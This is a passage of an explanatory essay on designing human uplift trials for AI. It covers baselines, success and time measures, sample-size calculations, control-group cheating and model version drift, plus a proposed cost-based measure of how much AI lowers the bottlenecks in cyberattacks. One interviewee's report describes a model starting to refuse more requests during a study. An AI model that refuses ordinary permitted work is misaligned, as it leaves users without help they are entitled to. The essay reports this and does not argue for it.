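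Beginners succeed 15% of the time without AI and 45% of the time with AI and the chapter, so the uplift is 30 points regardless of how well the agent does alone. If the agent alone also succeeds 45% of the time when it has the chapter, the beginners added nothing on average. If it succeeds 25% of the time, they contributed something, and if it succeeds 70% of the time, they hindered it, as the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study often did.

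People can change a model's answers without changing the average score. On the test about disease-causing organisms, Zhang and colleagues' novices with AI scored 41.3%, and the models alone averaged 41.1%. The novices may have left the models' answers alone, or they may have corrected some and introduced errors into about as many others. Comparing the results question by question would help show which happened.

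The person and the agent-only group must use the same system. Comparing a beginner who has a chatbot with an agent that can run code would mix the person's contribution with the difference between the tools, much as RAND's retest changed both the model and the way of using it. A researcher who knows the task may also put part of the answer into the request. Using the first messages that beginners sent in the trial avoids this. Running the agent 200 times on one harbour only shows how reliable it is on that harbour.

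### What to count

End-to-end completion is the measure closest to what people worry about, since a tide program that crashes is useless. But someone who gave up in the first hour and someone who was one line away from a working program count equally as failures.

Hong and colleagues recommend counting steps because it uses more of the information. But if the help comes mainly at the start, like the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial, the count can rise without any more people finishing. In an ordinary chain of tasks, the people who reach the later steps are also a selected group. Romero-Severson and colleagues proposed independent segments, which solve this problem because everyone attempts every part. A beginner who can't find the harbour's numbers, for example, receives them and goes on to the programming. Researchers can then learn where AI helps, but not how many people could do the whole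 job.

Measuring time can reveal a difference that counting successes would miss. Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, describe a review of bone surgery trials, 76 of which had 50 patients or fewer. Among these small trials, about 37% of those that measured a quantity, such as the time a fracture took to heal, had an acceptable chance of detecting a real effect, compared with 18.6% of those that recorded a yes-or-no result.

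A person who never finishes has no finishing time, so researchers should record them as unfinished at the deadline instead of leaving them out. Agents have also made task time harder to define. In a trial of experienced programmers, METR (2026) found that some worked on something else while their agents ran, and had trouble saying how long a task had taken. A study could separately record the hours a person spends working on the task and the total time from start to finish.

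A study can compare an agent with a hired programmer by adding up the cost of human labour, computing and equipment for each. These totals depend on wages and AI prices, which change, so the study should also report the hours worked and the amount of computing used.

The lowest skill level sufficient to carry out a technique is the measure that best fits the worry about beginners. Researchers would test everyone's skill beforehand, sort people into levels, and look for the lowest level at which, say, half finish. If AI lowers that level from third-year engineering students to people who have never programmed, it has enabled new people to carry out the technique. An average across all participants could miss this change. However, every level needs enough people, because with only ten in a level, one lucky success changes its success rate by ten percentage points.

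Task difficulty affects all these measures. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* piloted its tasks until less-educated participants found them challenging but could still complete them without AI. That left room to see improvement without everyone failing. Romero-Severson and colleagues want tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, and suggest making an easy task harder with a short time limit or incomplete materials. Such tasks are closer to the situation that worries people, but studies that use them need far more participants.

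### Why rare success defeats small trials

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Bhandari and colleagues apply the formula to rates of 5% and 10%, using second operations after ankle fractures as their example, and get 433 people per group. About 22 people would then succeed in one group and 43 in the other, a difference that chance alone rarely produces. With 76 people per group, about the size of the laboratory trial in Massachusetts, the expected numbers are roughly 4 and 8. By the same formula, a trial that size would detect the doubling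 only about one time in five.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

AI doubles the success rate in every row, but detecting the doubling takes more people when success is rarer. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The Massachusetts trial was a reasonable size for those rates, but far fewer people finished.

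Overestimating the effect can also leave a study with too few people. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out that halving the expected effect quadruples the number of people required. A stricter standard of proof raises that number further. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would limit false alarms to 0.5% for new claims about AI, so a study would need about 740 people per group to distinguish 5% from 10%.

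With 40 people in each of its four groups, the tide-table experiment is also too small to show how much of the AI's gain comes from retrieval. The 30-point gain among people with the chapter would have a 95% interval of about 11 to 49 points, which is enough to show that AI helps people who already have the source. The estimate for retrieval is the 35-point gain among people without the chapter minus that 30-point gain, or 5 points. Because all four groups add uncertainty to this difference, its interval would run from about −20 to 30 points, so retrieval could account for most of the AI's gain or none of it.

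With 200 people in each group, the interval narrows to between −6 and 16 points. The researchers could then say that the chapter replaces less than half of the AI's gain, which may be all they need. Showing with 80% power that it replaces any of that gain would take about 2,100 people per group. The guidelines' rule of thumb is that comparing two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect. That holds when the difference between the effects is as large as the effect itself, but here the difference is much smaller.

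Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical power at all. They argue that people differ so much in aptitude and motivation that carefully observing how beginners use the AI is more useful than a single yes-or-no result. Their own observations support this, because they found that a chatbot kept making up red buttons, which no calculation would have predicted. However, observation can't show that AI caused a higher success rate unless the difference is very large.

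Their rule for choosing a sample size is also hard to justify. They suggest testing about 100 people with AI if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. They don't explain why those two percentages should match. Even if the percentages do match, a sample of 100 people would miss a one-in-a-hundred event more than a third of the time.

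### Keeping the comparison fair

In July and August 2025, RAND researchers and their collaborators interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one. Their paper on randomised controlled trials (RCTs), *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), sorts the responses into nine problems and nine sets of remedies. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000, so most could not have detected a rise from 5% to 10%.

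The interviewees found it hard to say what "without AI" should mean. An AI coding assistant usually replaces older tools that already autocompleted lines of code, and many search engines now answer questions with AI. The interviewees wanted researchers to name the tools that AI displaces in each study and to agree on standard control groups.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gave its control group Google with the AI summaries switched off, though the researchers acknowledged that students would normally see those summaries. The AI group had ChatGPT but no search engine, so the study compared one tool with another and didn't measure what AI adds to the tools people already have.

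People in the control group can also cheat by using AI. One interviewee observed that a patient who doesn't get the drug in a clinical trial probably can't get it elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, warns that participants may use one after hours. In the tide-table example, if a quarter of the group given only the chapter secretly used AI, and succeeded as often as the group given AI, the chapter group's success rate would rise from 15% to 22.5%, and the measured gain would fall from 30 percentage points to 22.5.

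Suggested remedies for cheating include restricted laptops, separate rooms, and an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to it without penalty. In the Massachusetts trial, which blocked AI on its own devices, 4 of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used it. Excluding those four changed none of Hong and colleagues' conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

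Other people refuse to work without AI. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR let experienced programmers choose their own tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so METR thinks its results understate the benefit. METR paid less than in its earlier trial, which probably drove some people away too.

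Giving everyone the same task, as in the tide-table example, prevents people from choosing tasks that suit the AI. However, people may still drop out when they learn that they won't get the AI. Researchers should therefore count each person in their randomly assigned group, even if they drop out.

AI literacy, meaning skill in using AI, varies between participants too. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used such tools, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone, or measure this skill first and balance it across the groups. Training reduces the differences, but it also makes participants less like beginners who would have to learn the tools alone. To measure the effect of practice, a trial could train half of the participants.

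Participants also know whether they have AI, and there is no placebo for it. Paskov and colleagues point out that whether this is a flaw depends on what the study is meant to measure. High expectations of the assistant distort a measurement of what the model can do, but they are also part of how people use it outside a trial.

Models can change during a study. One interviewee saw what was supposedly the same model begin to refuse more requests, with no way to get the earlier version back. If everyone in the AI group gets the change at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but it measures a changing product. The interviewees wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. The Massachusetts trial instead gave its AI group new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in August 2025. This was closer to ordinary use and kept the results current for longer, but nobody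 can now tell how much each model contributed.

All results go out of date, but trials are harder to update than benchmarks. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, while a new trial needs new people. The baseline can also change from one trial to the next. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed without AI, and each year's models raise that by another 10 percentage points. If every study gives its control group last year's models, three yearly studies will each find a 10-point gain, while success rises from 10% to 40%. An interviewee said that a gradual rise like this can go unnoticed.

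OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks avoid the problem by using the tools available in a fixed year as the baseline. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also proposed shared libraries of tasks, so that later studies could at least repeat the same exercise. One interviewee wanted researchers to state whether their studies measure how well people use AI today or how well they might in a few years.

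The interviewees proposed these remedies, and nobody has tested how well they work together. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, and the interviews predate the coding agents that solved RAND's exercises.

### Costs at the bottlenecks

A trial of beginners can miss a change that matters to everyone else. If AI lets a skilled team do in a week what used to take it six months, the number of people able to do it may not change. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring such changes as costs.

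The team starts with a collection of typical cyberattacks, divided into stages. For each stage, they ask how much time, effort and knowledge it has traditionally required and how easily an attacker can repeat it on other targets. They then design tests for the bottlenecks, the stages where attackers usually struggle, and combine the amounts by which AI reduces these demands into one score. The method is modeled on how economists measure inflation, by pricing a representative basket of goods and updating the basket as habits change.

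How much time an AI saves on the tide table depends on whether it speeds up the bottleneck. Suppose a beginner needs 2 hours to find the harbour's numbers, 30 to write the program and 3 to check it. Halving the time for finding the numbers would save 1 of the 35 hours, while cutting the programming to 3 hours would save 27.

The main objection is that the team didn't measure how many hours or how much expertise the model would save. Its tests recorded how often an agent running Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 50 exercises, and no people did the same exercises with or without AI. The agent solved 12 of them, and 16% of its 1,270 attempts succeeded. The researchers also criticise earlier capture-the-flag exercises as artificially simple. Their own tests use the same format, though some involve several connected machines.

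The proposed single score would weight each stage or type of attack by how common or how critical it is, but the exact weights are left open. The choice of weights can change the result substantially. If AI cuts the cost of one stage by 80% and another by 10%, the average saving is 45% when the two count equally, but 17% when the second counts nine times as much. Publishing the saving at each stage would avoid this problem, though several figures are less convenient to report than one.

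Measuring the time or money AI saves works less well for beginners than for skilled teams. A beginner who can't write the program at all has no baseline number of hours to compare against, unless the researchers use the price of hiring someone instead. The collection of attacks also draws heavily on organised hacking groups' attempts to use Google's AI, and a beginner's bottlenecks may be at different steps. Those bottlenecks may also change as AI speeds up some steps. Once AI writes the program in 3 hours, finding the numbers and checking the result take up most of the remaining time.

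Researchers could record the hours spent on each stage in all four groups of the tide-table experiment, because a drop in total hours doesn't show what caused it. If the chapter shortens only the search for the harbour's numbers, and the assistant still cuts the programming from 30 hours to 3 for people who have the chapter, the time saved comes mainly from execution help.
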